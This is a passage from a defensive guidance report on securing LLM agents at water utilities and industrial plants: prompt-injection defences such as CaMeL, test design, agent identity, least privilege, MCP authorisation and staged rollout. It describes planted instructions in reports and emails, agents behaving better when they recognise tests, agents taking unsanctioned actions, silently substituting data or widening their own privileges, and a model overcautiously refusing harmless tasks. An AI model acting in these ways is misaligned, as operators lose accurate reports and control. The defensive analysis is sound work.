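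5. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check a security policy. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

If a sensor's description contained a hidden instruction to email the site's network plans to an outsider, the reading model might copy that instruction into its answer. But the program has no step that sends email, and nothing in the sensor list can add one. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

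Using CaMeL in each agent separately leaves a gap. If one agent includes outside text in its request to another, the second agent's planner treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues close the gap with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

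The average combines very different results for each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had few successful attacks to prevent on the newest models in this test. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for those two models.

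Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to complete its plan before seeing any data. If the map database returned no record for a pipe, the leak agent could not search old repair reports unless the plan already included that step. A utility that chose an agent over a script for its ability to improvise would lose some of that ability.

A more worrying failure for an operator occurred when an agent could not find data for the requested equipment or dates and sometimes returned data for similar equipment or nearby dates instead. The program had no step to detect the substitution, so it carried on. A utility using such a design should have the program check the asset number and time of every reading before using it.

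*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on 60 tasks in shopping, software management and everyday administration. Every task required the agent to change its plan mid-task and follow some helpful instruction from outside. The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model trained to resist injection.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
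|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem irrelevant at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
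| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks largely because every task in the test requires replanning, which a fixed program cannot do. In AgentDojo, an older and widely used benchmark, only 6 of 97 tasks require it. Most operators' work probably falls between the two. An operator that counted its past leak investigations when considering a script can also use that count to judge where its own work falls. CaMeL suits work in which requests vary widely but the steps for each are predictable, such as answering engineers' questions about equipment.

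On these figures, the trained model is more practical than the filters, although it still lets through one attack in eleven. Li and colleagues used a fixed attack and chose older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on well-known attacks. Designs that track the flow of information resisted Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker much better than filters did, though CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

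All three comparisons call for some caution, because each has at least one author who helped design a defence it tests. But in all three, software outside the model gave the strongest protection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compares defences inside the model's input, which earlier adaptive attacks had beaten more than 90% of the time, with one enforced by outside software. Attacks on the outside defence succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after it, in a very small sample.

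Even a well-built CaMeL system has weaknesses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that false outside data can still steer an agent from one branch of its approved plan to another. If a plan includes "isolate the pump if the reading is above the limit", a false reading can trigger the isolation. The system also depends on correctly written security policies. The interpreter can introduce errors too, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing CaMeL's restricted version of Python with a simpler language that is easier to analyse.

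Alternatives may reduce the inconvenience. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, a system that tracks information without splitting the agent into a planner and a reader. It stopped all but one attack on the AgentDojo benchmark and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. The benchmark counted the remaining attack as successful because the agent quoted a review that mentioned another hotel, although it booked the right one.

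A well-trained model with narrow permissions may be adequate for an agent that only drafts documents for a person to check. If text from the public can reach a tool that changes a live service, the operator should either require a design that keeps this text out of the agent's plan or leave out the tool. Such a design may not be widely available from commercial vendors yet, so an operator should ask about it early in the purchase.

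### Testing the agent before it goes live

Published results help an operator choose an agent, but they don't cover its own tools and data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building test scenarios from the threat model, including unusual cases, and repeating them under different conditions. For the leak agent, a test plan might vary the following:

| What to vary | Example | What it could reveal |
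|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A faulty flow meter, a missing map record, or a repair report with a harmless planted instruction | Errors with and without an attacker |
| Autonomy level | A fixed sequence of steps, then free planning | Whether the extra freedom is worth the added failures |
| Tools | With and without web search or the ability to run code | Harmful combinations of tools |
| Other agents | Alone, then with the planning and records agents | Errors that spread at handovers |
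| Conditions | A slow database or an unavailable tool | Invented results and endless retries |

Each scenario needs many runs because the agent's output varies. If an agent fails a scenario in 5% of runs, one run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 60% chance. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing twenty scenarios with three sets of tools would need 3,540 runs. Software can do most of these runs unattended, but an operator with a limited budget should put the repetitions into scenarios where a failure would do serious or irreversible harm.

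Testers should judge a run by what the agent did, using the record of tool calls and the state of the test systems afterwards. The agent's final message is unreliable evidence, because most successful attacks in the public competition required the agent to carry out the harmful action and then give the user an answer that showed no sign of it. The scoring method also affects the result. In *INFUSE*, 19.6% of attack runs counted as successful when a language model judged them, and 15.4% when simpler automatic checks were used. People should review a sample of the runs, including some that passed.

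In red teaming, skilled people try to make the agent misbehave so that they can find problems the ordinary test scenarios didn't anticipate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend testing whether an agent can bypass its own filters, monitors and approval steps. At a utility, the red team should include a control-room engineer, who will know which plausible requests would be dangerous on a particular day.

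All of this should be done in a sandbox with copies of the operator's systems. The incidents of 2026 suggest three precautions. Someone other than the person who built the sandbox should try to reach the internet and the live network from inside it. The test accounts should not work outside the sandbox. The team should also check that its fictional company names and web addresses don't belong to anyone, since Google's test target shared its name with a real company.

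The operator should use its risk tolerances to set the pass marks before testing starts. For the leak agent, the operator might require no unauthorised tool calls in any run and the correct pipe in at least 98% of drafts. The vendor will usually fix the cases that failed, so the operator should keep some scenarios back for the retest.

### What a passed test does not show

Passing a test shows only that the agent withstood the attacks the testers thought of and avoided the kind of failure they were looking for. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. The following month, the same model took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. An agent can evidently resist other people's instructions and still pursue its own task recklessly.

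Agents may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they would in deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this partly to developers optimising agents for performance on key tests.

Recognizing a test can also make a model refuse harmless work. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks and became overcautious. If so, the benchmark made the model look less useful than it would be in ordinary work, and possibly more secure.

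An operator can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real past work with a few altered documents, rather than using invented scenarios. It should keep its test scenarios private, since published ones may end up in training data. It can also compare how the agent behaves in tests and in early service, for example how often it asks for help or uses an unusual tool. A marked difference would be a reason to distrust the test results.

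None of these measures can rule out that the model reliably distinguishes tests from real work, so the operator should set permissions assuming that the agent will sometimes fail in ways the tests missed.

### Checking models, libraries and third-party agents

Tests also reveal little about a tampered component, because it may behave normally until it receives a particular input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to verify that outside components come from trusted sources and to keep a trusted registry of them. For each component, the registry could record the supplier, exact version, approver and date of the last check.

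A software bill of materials, which lists an agent's software components, helps to fill in the registry. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the operator can search these lists and find every affected agent within minutes. But the lists do not show whether the components are safe, and they go out of date if an agent downloads new packages while it works. Such packages can be malicious, like the one an Anthropic agent published in 2026, so an operator should block these downloads or restrict them to its own store of approved packages.

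Pinning a version means fixing the exact release that the agent may use. For a library or model that the operator runs itself, the software can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and refuse to load the file if the hash differs from the approved one. This check detects tampering after approval, but not a flaw or hidden behaviour already present at approval.

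An operator cannot take a fingerprint of a hosted model, but it can ask the vendor for a named version that stays fixed and run a set of standard tasks every night to look for unannounced changes. Outputs vary, so if the agent normally passes 95% of 200 independent tasks, chance alone will often move the result by one or two percentage points. A fall to 92% could still be chance, but a fall to 85% almost certainly means something has changed.

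Third-party agents are the hardest components to check because each has its own model, tools and suppliers. The operator should ask for the same documents as for its main agent and test the two agents together, since one can pass on outside text that the other treats as a trusted instruction. If the supplier won't say which model its agent uses or when that model changes, the operator can't pin a version and has little reason to rely on earlier tests.

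After a model update, the operator should repeat its own tests even if the new version has better published results. Mythos 5 set a record on prompt injection but scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. An update can also break a working defence, for example if the new model writes plans that the existing security policies don't cover.

Pinning conflicts with the need to install security patches quickly. A full test programme may take weeks, and attackers can use a published flaw much sooner. Shorter tests covering the agent's most harmful possible actions could allow operators to install an urgent patch within a day and run the remaining tests afterwards. The botched patches linked to the bank outages of November 2026 suggest that skipping the tests altogether is also risky.

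## Which tools and permissions should an agent have?

Tests will miss some of the ways an agent can fail, so an operator should choose tools and permissions that keep the damage small. Take the agent that schedules pump maintenance. A district supervisor asks it to arrange a repair of pump B, and the agent decides to ask the control room to take the pump out of service. For privileged calls like this one, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend fresh proof of identity, a central policy check and a short-lived credential. With checks in the tool as well, the call would go through six steps:

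1. The agent proves its identity. The software around the model signs a new random message with a private key that only this agent holds. An intruder who knows the agent's name, or who has recorded an earlier exchange, therefore can't pose as the agent.
2. A policy decision point, which is a central program that allows or refuses each call, checks the agent, the user, the task and the target. It confirms that both the agent and the supervisor may request isolations, that the work order is open, and that it names pump B. This prevents the agent from relying on an out-of-date approval or using rights that the supervisor lacks.
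3. An issuing service creates a credential that works for one tool, one pump and five minutes. A thief who copies it can't use it on the billing system, or on anything next week.
4. The tool checks the credential and then the parameters. It might refuse any isolation longer than eight hours, or any request made while pump A is not running. This catches a harmful request from an agent that has every right to make requests.
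5. The tool passes the request to the control room for approval. Both the tool and the policy decision point log the agent, user, work order, parameters and result, and they log refusals too. The agent has no write access to the log, so nobody can use it to hide what happened.
6. The credential expires, so the access that this job needed is not still there for the next job or for an intruder.

The surrounding software can hold the key and the credential, so the model never needs to receive either. A planted instruction cannot make the model reveal a secret it never received.

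The model should not define the task either. The software should take the work order number from the supervisor's original request, because a manipulated agent could misstate its task to pass the policy check. The agencies also recommend cryptographic checks to detect tampering with a task's definition.

Some harm is still possible. A sentence planted in an old repair report might lead the agent to request eight hours when two would do, and the request would pass every check. But the utility would then lose the use of at most one pump for eight hours, and control-room staff can still refuse the request.

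### Why each agent needs its own identity

Suppose three agents share an account, and the log shows that this account deleted 200 pipe records. The log doesn't show which agent did it, or whether a person was using the account. Changing the account's key would stop all three agents, so staff may hesitate to do it. If each agent has its own identity, staff can see in the log which one deleted the records and revoke its key without stopping the others.

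NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, describes how people commonly share their own passwords with agents. Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, which are fixed strings that one program sends another to gain access. An API key doesn't prove who sent it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Similarly, when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's login, its actions look like the employee's.

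A separate identity is not enough if the key never changes, because an intruder who copied the key two years ago would produce the same log entries as the agent. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private key so that a stolen token is useless without that key. For companies' internal systems, NIST also recommends building on SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs.

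The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a registry of agents and denying access to any agent or key not listed in it. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. An unregistered agent may be unauthorised, and a registered agent that nobody uses any more still has a working identity that someone could steal. For each agent, the registry could record the owner, role, tools, model version and the date its identity expires.

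Even a perfect identity system shows only which software made a call. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves it is running the expected, unmodified code. But an instruction planted by an attacker changes neither the agent's key nor its code, so an agent under the attacker's influence would still pass both checks.

### Limiting the agent to the user's rights

An agent becomes a confused deputy when it can do more than the person it is acting for. To prevent this, the policy decision point should allow only what the agent, the user and the task all permit:

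*allowed actions = agent's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ task's needs*

The pump agent serves every district, so its own rights let it request isolations for all 40 of the utility's pumps. The supervisor is responsible for 12 of them, and the work order names one. The system checks all three limits, so the agent can request isolation only for the pump in the work order. If the system checked only the agent's own rights, the supervisor could use the agent to request isolations for the 28 pumps outside the supervisor's responsibility, and so could anyone who planted an instruction.

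Limiting an agent to the permissions its task needs matters most when the user has wide rights. If an administrator asks an agent to summarise an inbox, the agent needs permission only to read that inbox. If it has the administrator's full access, an attacker could exploit that access by planting an instruction in one of the emails.

Some agent runs start without a user, as when abnormal flow data trigger the leak agent. The operator can give such a trigger its own narrow permissions, as it would a user. In this case, they would let the agent read sensors, maps and crew schedules and create drafts. If a customer's fault report starts the run, the operator should permit only actions it would let a stranger trigger, such as creating a draft for staff to review.

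### When one agent delegates to another

The pump agent might call a second agent to check whether the spare parts are in stock. If the second agent uses the pump agent's credential, the log will attribute both agents' actions to the pump agent. The second agent will also be able to request isolations, which it doesn't need to do to check stock. The second agent should have its own identity, with permission only to check stock.

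A grant should record who gave it, who received it, what it permits, what task it is for and when it expires. Here, the record would show the chain from the supervisor to the pump agent and then to the parts agent. Each grant should pass on only rights that the giver holds, and should end no later than the grant above it. If the supervisor's grant ends at 2 p.m., the parts agent's must end by then, and cancelling the supervisor's grant should also cancel the parts agent's. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that is meant to carry this information along a chain of people and agents, so that rights can narrow at each step.

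The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Blocking an agent from its own registry entry is not enough, because it may be able to widen its privileges indirectly. A coding agent that can write to the folder containing the access policies could edit one of them, and another agent could create a new agent with a broader role. The operator should therefore keep the registry, the policies and the accounts that manage them out of every agent's reach.

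Software can safely reduce an agent's permissions automatically, but a person should decide whether to restore them. The agencies recommend software that restricts an agent when it behaves unexpectedly.

On a hosted service, the vendor's agents may delegate to one another while the operator sees only one identity. The operator can ask the vendor for the grant records. Without them, it should assess the group as one agent that holds all of its members' permissions.

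### Designing tools that limit mistakes

The pump agent could have a tool that runs any command on the maintenance server, or one that accepts only a pump, a start time and a number of hours. If the utility has 40 pumps, and start times are limited to quarter-hours over the next day and durations to whole hours up to eight, the second tool has 30,720 possible calls (40 × 96 × 8). A programmer can write rules that cover all of them, but nobody can list everything the general command tool could do. A tool that could change only a few named settings would not have allowed the deletion reported in the Amazon outage.

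An agent should read and write data through separate tools with separate accounts. The reading account should have no write permission in the database itself. Then neither a bug in the tool nor an oddly worded query can turn a read into a write.

Programmers should enforce limits on a tool's input values in its code, since the model may ignore a limit that appears only in the tool's description. Some limits must also apply across calls, because a tool that isolates one pump per call can isolate ten pumps in ten calls unless it also limits the total.

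A rule that one of two pumps must keep running can also fail because of timing. Suppose the agent requests the isolation of pumps A and B within the same second. The tool checks that B is running before it accepts the request for A, and that A is running before it accepts the request for B. Both checks pass because neither pump has been isolated yet. The tool can avoid this by handling requests one at a time and counting a pump as out of service as soon as it accepts the request to isolate it. A cap on calls per minute also gives staff more time to notice a problem.

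The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, which the operator regularly verifies. The operator should pin each tool's description as well as its code, because a reworded description can change which tool the model picks. To do this, the operator can store a hash of the approved description and block the tool if the hash changes.

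If a vendor hosts the tool, the operator can pin only the parts it can see: the tool's name, parameters and description. The vendor could still change the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. For privileged actions, an operator with the necessary staff would do better to host the tool in-house.

### Separating planning, reading and acting

The agencies suggest separating duties among agents with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", but leave the details to the designer. For pump maintenance, the roles could work like this:

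| Role | What it does | What it can access | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Breaks the job into steps and assigns them | The task and the other agents' structured results | Plant data, outside text or tools that change anything |
| Reader | Finds the pump's fault history and status | Repair reports, manuals and live readings | Any tool that writes or sends |
| Actuator | Submits the isolation request | The isolation tool | Repair reports, email or web pages |

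A contractor's report could still contain an instruction that misleads the Reader, but the Reader has no tool to carry it out. This design resembles CaMeL's separate planning and reading models. The instruction could still reach the Actuator in free text, so the Reader should return only fixed fields, such as a pump number, a fault code from an approved list and an estimated repair time.

The policy decision point can grant rights directly to the Reader and the Actuator for each task. The Orchestrator should not hold their rights in order to hand them out, because that would make it the most powerful of the three agents.

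The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. Ideally, those agents would run on different models. A simple job such as drafting a leak report may not justify three agents, but the operator can still give a single agent separate tools for reading and writing.

### What the Model Context Protocol does

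Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed. An MCP server provides a set of tools and describes each one. An MCP client in the agent's software lists these tools for the model and sends the model's calls to the server. A utility can therefore connect its map database once and use it with agents from several vendors. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the number at the start of the year. Anthropic has given the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

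The version of 28 July 2026 is the latest specification. Its authorisation rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act with a limited token instead of a password. A typical connection to a remote server works as follows:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and indicates where to get one and which permissions, called scopes, the call needs.
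2. The client asks the authorisation server for a token and names the MCP server that it wants to use. If the agent is acting for a person, that person approves the request.
3. The client sends the token with every call. The MCP server must reject any token that was issued for a different server.
4. If a later call needs more permission, the server refuses it and names the missing scope, and the client can ask for a new token.

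The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service. If the map server needs data from the billing system, it must get a separate token. Otherwise the billing system could not distinguish the map server from the agent, and a token stolen from one system would also give access to the other.

The July version of MCP made six changes to authorisation. For example, clients must now check which authorisation server sent a response if the response includes that information. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the foundation's own account, says that none of the six is a fundamentally new concept and that they clarify how to apply established OAuth practice to agents.

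The protocol leaves a good deal for the operator to decide:

| Subject | What the July 2026 version provides | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use authorisation | It is optional | Require it for every remote server |
| Servers on the agent's own machine | They take credentials from their surroundings and do not use these rules | Run them under restricted accounts and protect the stored credentials |
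| Length of access | Tokens should be short-lived | Set the actual time limit |
| Choice of permissions | Servers should name the scopes that a call needs | Decide whether this agent should have them for this task |

*MCP's Auth Hardening*, by Tigera, which sells network security software, lists four gaps: agent identity, authorisation of each request, delegation and audit. Authorisation of each request is a gap even though the client sends a token with every call, because a token that permits isolation requests is still valid when the request names the wrong pump. The policy decision point must still check the pump against the work order.

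Two of the protocol's defaults also work against least privilege. If a server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum, so the operator should check that it does. When a client asks for more permission during a task, it should request its earlier scopes as well as the new ones. This avoids interruptions, but an agent on a long job can accumulate every scope it has needed since it started. Operators can limit this by issuing new tokens for each task and by setting the authorisation server to refuse powerful scopes to agents that only read.

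An optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets a company control access to MCP servers centrally, through the system that manages its employees' logins. It would suit an operator with many servers. MCP servers can also label tools as read-only or destructive, but an operator should treat such a label as a claim by the server's developer and enforce the restriction through the permissions of the tool's account.

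### How far practice lags, and where NIST's work stands

Many organisations do not yet manage agents this way, but it is hard to say how many. NIST based its account of shared passwords and static keys on public comments and discussions with companies in the field, and did not estimate how common each practice is.

The surveys of autumn 2026 help only a little. *AI Agents and Machine Identities Widen Enterprise Security Exposure* (Bosch, 2026) covers SpyCloud research suggesting that the credentials software uses are a growing risk, that companies govern AI inconsistently, and that they still have problems with outside parties' access to their systems. SpyCloud sells identity protection, so it benefits from concern about these risks. The investment firm a16z surveyed 100 heads of security at companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to *The New Security Agenda* (Trent, 2026), 87%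 expected security spending to rise, partly because their own AI systems gave attackers more to aim at. That figure does not show whether agents have their own identities, and large companies may not resemble a town's water department.

NIST's project on agent identity is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on 5 February 2026, with comments due by 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also describes a planned demonstration project.

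NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet published a tested design that operators could copy, but they do not need to wait for one, because NIST considers existing standards sufficient to give agents narrow, short-lived credentials.

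### Do detailed permissions cost more than the agent saves?

Building and maintaining an agent's tools and policies can take more staff time than the agent saves, especially if the rules need constant attention. Suppose a utility's pump agent saves ten hours of staff time a week, and its tools and policies take 120 hours to build. If upkeep takes two hours a week, the utility recovers those 120 hours in 15 weeks. If every change requires a meeting and upkeep takes nine hours a week, recovery takes 120 weeks, by which time the utility will probably have replaced the agent. Upkeep therefore deserves more attention than the initial work.

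An operator can keep costs down by building one registry and one policy decision point for all its agents, reserving the full six-step sequence for calls that change something, and giving an agent a read-only credential that lasts a whole shift. Permissions set by type of task are also easier to maintain than permissions set for each job. A small utility may need only one account for reading and one for creating drafts.

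If rules are so tight that the software keeps refusing legitimate work, someone will eventually grant the agent broad access to stop the refusals. Operators can review refused calls each week to find where the agent needs one more narrow function. In the same review, they can remove permissions that no run has used for several months, unless those permissions exist for emergencies.

The policy decision point also adds a point of failure. If it goes down, the agent's privileged calls should stop, so staff need to be able to do the job without the agent.

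Sometimes an agent with narrow permissions will still cost more than it is worth. The operator should then reconsider using the agent before loosening its permissions, because an agent with broad permissions looks cheaper only because the calculation leaves out the damage it could do. A script that needs two permissions may be a better purchase.

### Controllers that cannot check who is calling

All of this assumes that the system receiving the command can check a credential, and many older controllers cannot. Modbus, a 1979 protocol still common in industrial plants, has no authentication in its original form. A message contains a device number, an operation code, an address and, for a write, a new value, but nothing about the sender. A controller will act on any valid message that reaches it.

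An operator can put a gateway in front of such a controller. The gateway is a separate program that accepts calls from the agent, performs the checks that the controller cannot, and only then sends a Modbus message. A gateway for an agent that only needs readings can be built to send only read operations.

The gateway can also prevent unit errors. A controller may store an oxygen target of 2.50 milligrams per litre as the number 250. If an agent writes 2,500, the message is valid, but the target is ten times too high. A gateway function that accepts milligrams per litre can reject values outside the normal range and convert the rest.

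A gateway protects the controller only if the agent, and anyone who takes control of it, has no other route to the controller. Whether there is another route depends on how the operator divides its network. The gateway also has to keep the log, because the controller's own records won't identify the agent. Engineers can also program limits into the controller so that it rejects an unsafe target even if the gateway fails.

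Newer versions of Modbus and some other protocols support authentication, but many old controllers cannot run them. Operators can leave write functions out of the gateway until they replace these controllers.

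## How should an agent be brought into service, and how close to physical equipment?

An operator should choose an agent's task before designing any gateway, because the agent needs a route to a controller only if the task involves that controller. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet they begin the same document by stating that agents already support mission-critical capabilities. They also recommend controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. An operator that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little use for those controls.

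One way to reconcile the two is to read the controls as a safeguard in case an agent with a low-risk task strays into a riskier one, which the agencies ask developers to build in mechanisms to prevent. Another is to read low-risk tasks as the starting point, since the agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases and conclude that deployment should begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks. The second reading fits more of the document, although the first fits the word "only" better.

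The agencies don't define low risk. A practical way to judge it is by the worst outcome the agent's permissions allow. Drafting work orders is low-risk if the agent's account can only create drafts, but not if it can also change set points. An operator can make some tasks low-risk by removing permissions. This doesn't work for an agent that opens and closes a sluice gate, because it needs the dangerous permission to do its job.

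Sensitivity needs a separate check. An agent with read-only access to network diagrams can't move equipment, but it would still fail the non-sensitive half of the rule, because CISA and its partners list such diagrams among the data with lasting value to attackers.

### What the joint OT guidance asks of an agent

CISA and its partners set out four principles for AI of all kinds in OT. For an agent, they amount to roughly this:

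| Principle | What the operator needs for an agent |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Staff who can check the agent's output against another source, such as a vibration sensor or their own inspection, and can run the equipment without it |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | A comparison with established technology, protection for OT data, and a vendor that discloses embedded AI and lets the operator turn it off |
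| Establish governance and assurance | Senior leaders, OT engineers and security staff who share the decisions, tests outside production, and a performance threshold below which the plant returns to non-AI systems |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | An inventory of AI components, logs that distinguish the agent from people and other machines, and a procedure for bypassing the agent |

Under the third principle, testing starts on equipment built for testing. It then moves to more realistic systems, including hardware-in-the-loop setups, in which real controllers run a simulated process. The agent should enter production for further tests only after these stages.

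The agencies illustrate the second principle with a fictional tool that predicts generator failures. It must give 30 days' warning, reduce downtime by 25% and keep its data collection within 80% of the network's bandwidth. A proposal for an agent should be as specific, and the bandwidth limit is worth copying because an agent that keeps retrying a query could overload an old plant network.

The agencies write that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They don't define a safety decision. Deciding whether to shut down an overheating boiler clearly counts, but choosing which crew inspects a pipe usually doesn't. A cautious operator could include any decision that might injure someone or damage equipment if nobody corrected it.

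The agencies' advice is less strict for control that involves no safety decision. They tell operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop, but don't prohibit it. Their reasons are safety concerns and delays, and they warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them.

### Getting data out without opening a way in

An agent that logs in to the site historian for each reading has a standing path into the OT network, which anyone who takes over the agent can also use. CISA and its partners prefer push-based designs, in which a program inside the OT network sends out the data the agent needs and the agent reads the copy. The firewall can then block every connection that starts outside the OT network. For data bound for business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, where staff can check data before it leaves.

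The strictest form of one-way transfer is a data diode, a device with an optical transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other. Unlike a firewall, a diode can't be misconfigured to let a command back through. The receiver can't request lost messages, so the sending software has to number or repeat its messages. The agent can't request extra readings either, which removes some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

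Pushed data can also be out of date. If the OT network sends readings every 15 minutes, the maintenance agent's data may show pump A running when it stopped 14 minutes ago. Before anyone isolates pump B, a live reading on the OT side therefore has to confirm that pump A is running. If the agent's request has to reach OT at all, it should travel by a separate, much narrower path, or a person should enter it by hand.

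CISA and its partners also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control may be a weak fallback, since only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, cites the survey, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. An operator should therefore keep the conventional controller working underneath the agent, and run manual drills that last as long as it expects to need manual control.

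### The gap between the IT and OT guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write about agents in IT environments and refer readers to the joint OT guidance for OT governance. CSA's addendum also deals mainly with IT capabilities. CISA and its partners include agents in their scope, but their detailed examples concern predictive maintenance, where a model produces a forecast and cannot act on it.

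The existing guidance therefore doesn't fully cover an LLM agent that plans its own steps and can change something in OT. The detailed advice on delegation and tool permissions was written for systems where an action can usually wait, and the advice on physical processes barely covers agents that choose their own sequence of commands. Technical standards don't fill the gap, since CISA and its partners find that current international AI standards broadly suit IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

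The operator still has to work out, for its own plant, how quickly each action must finish, what the equipment should do if the agent stops halfway, and which permitted commands become dangerous in combination. The STPA method helps identify the dangerous combinations, but only engineers who know the process can answer the first two questions.

### A staged rollout

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that continuous evaluation decide when an agent gains access and when it loses it. They leave the stages and the evidence to the operator. A water utility might use these:

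| Stage | Access allowed | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Copies of past records and simulated tools | It meets the pass marks on past cases, rare faults and planted instructions | A serious failure returns it to the developer |
| Read-only advice | Pushed copies of live data and no tool that writes | Over several months, its advice is at least as good as staff decisions on the same cases | Advice that would have caused harm, or results well below those in replay |
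| Drafts that staff carry out | An account that can create drafts and nothing else | Staff rarely need to correct a draft, and checks in the field confirm that the drafts were right | A harmful draft that staff approved |
| Bounded actions | A few reversible actions within fixed limits | Months without a harmful action, and drills in which staff took over in time | An unexplained attempt to exceed a limit, or a near miss |
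| Wider autonomy | One new action or wider limit at a time | A new risk assessment and fresh tests for each addition | Any of the events above, or a model change that the operator hasn't tested |

Replay is cheap and safe, but it is easy to get wrong. If the leak agent is tested on a case from last March, it must see only what the utility knew at the time, not the repair report that gives the answer. The records also show only the results of what staff did. If the agent would have sent the crew to another street, nobody knows what the crew would have found. A simulator can show what would have happened in a physical process, but only under conditions that its builders modelled.

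Hiding the agent's suggestions from staff makes sense for the first few weeks of the advice stage. Staff who have already seen a suggestion may simply follow it, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right.

Live evidence accumulates slowly when the agent's task is infrequent. If the leak agent produces three drafts a week, it needs almost two years to reach 300. Even with no failures in those 300, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Replay can supply many more cases, and live service shows whether those cases were realistic.

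A chemical plant in Japan provides the most detailed example of such a rollout, described in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). At ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant, staff had been adjusting two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the tower's liquid level stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa replaced this work in steps:

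1. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI on it.
2. Engineers examined the AI's control actions, and returned it to training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.
3. For six months, staff reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
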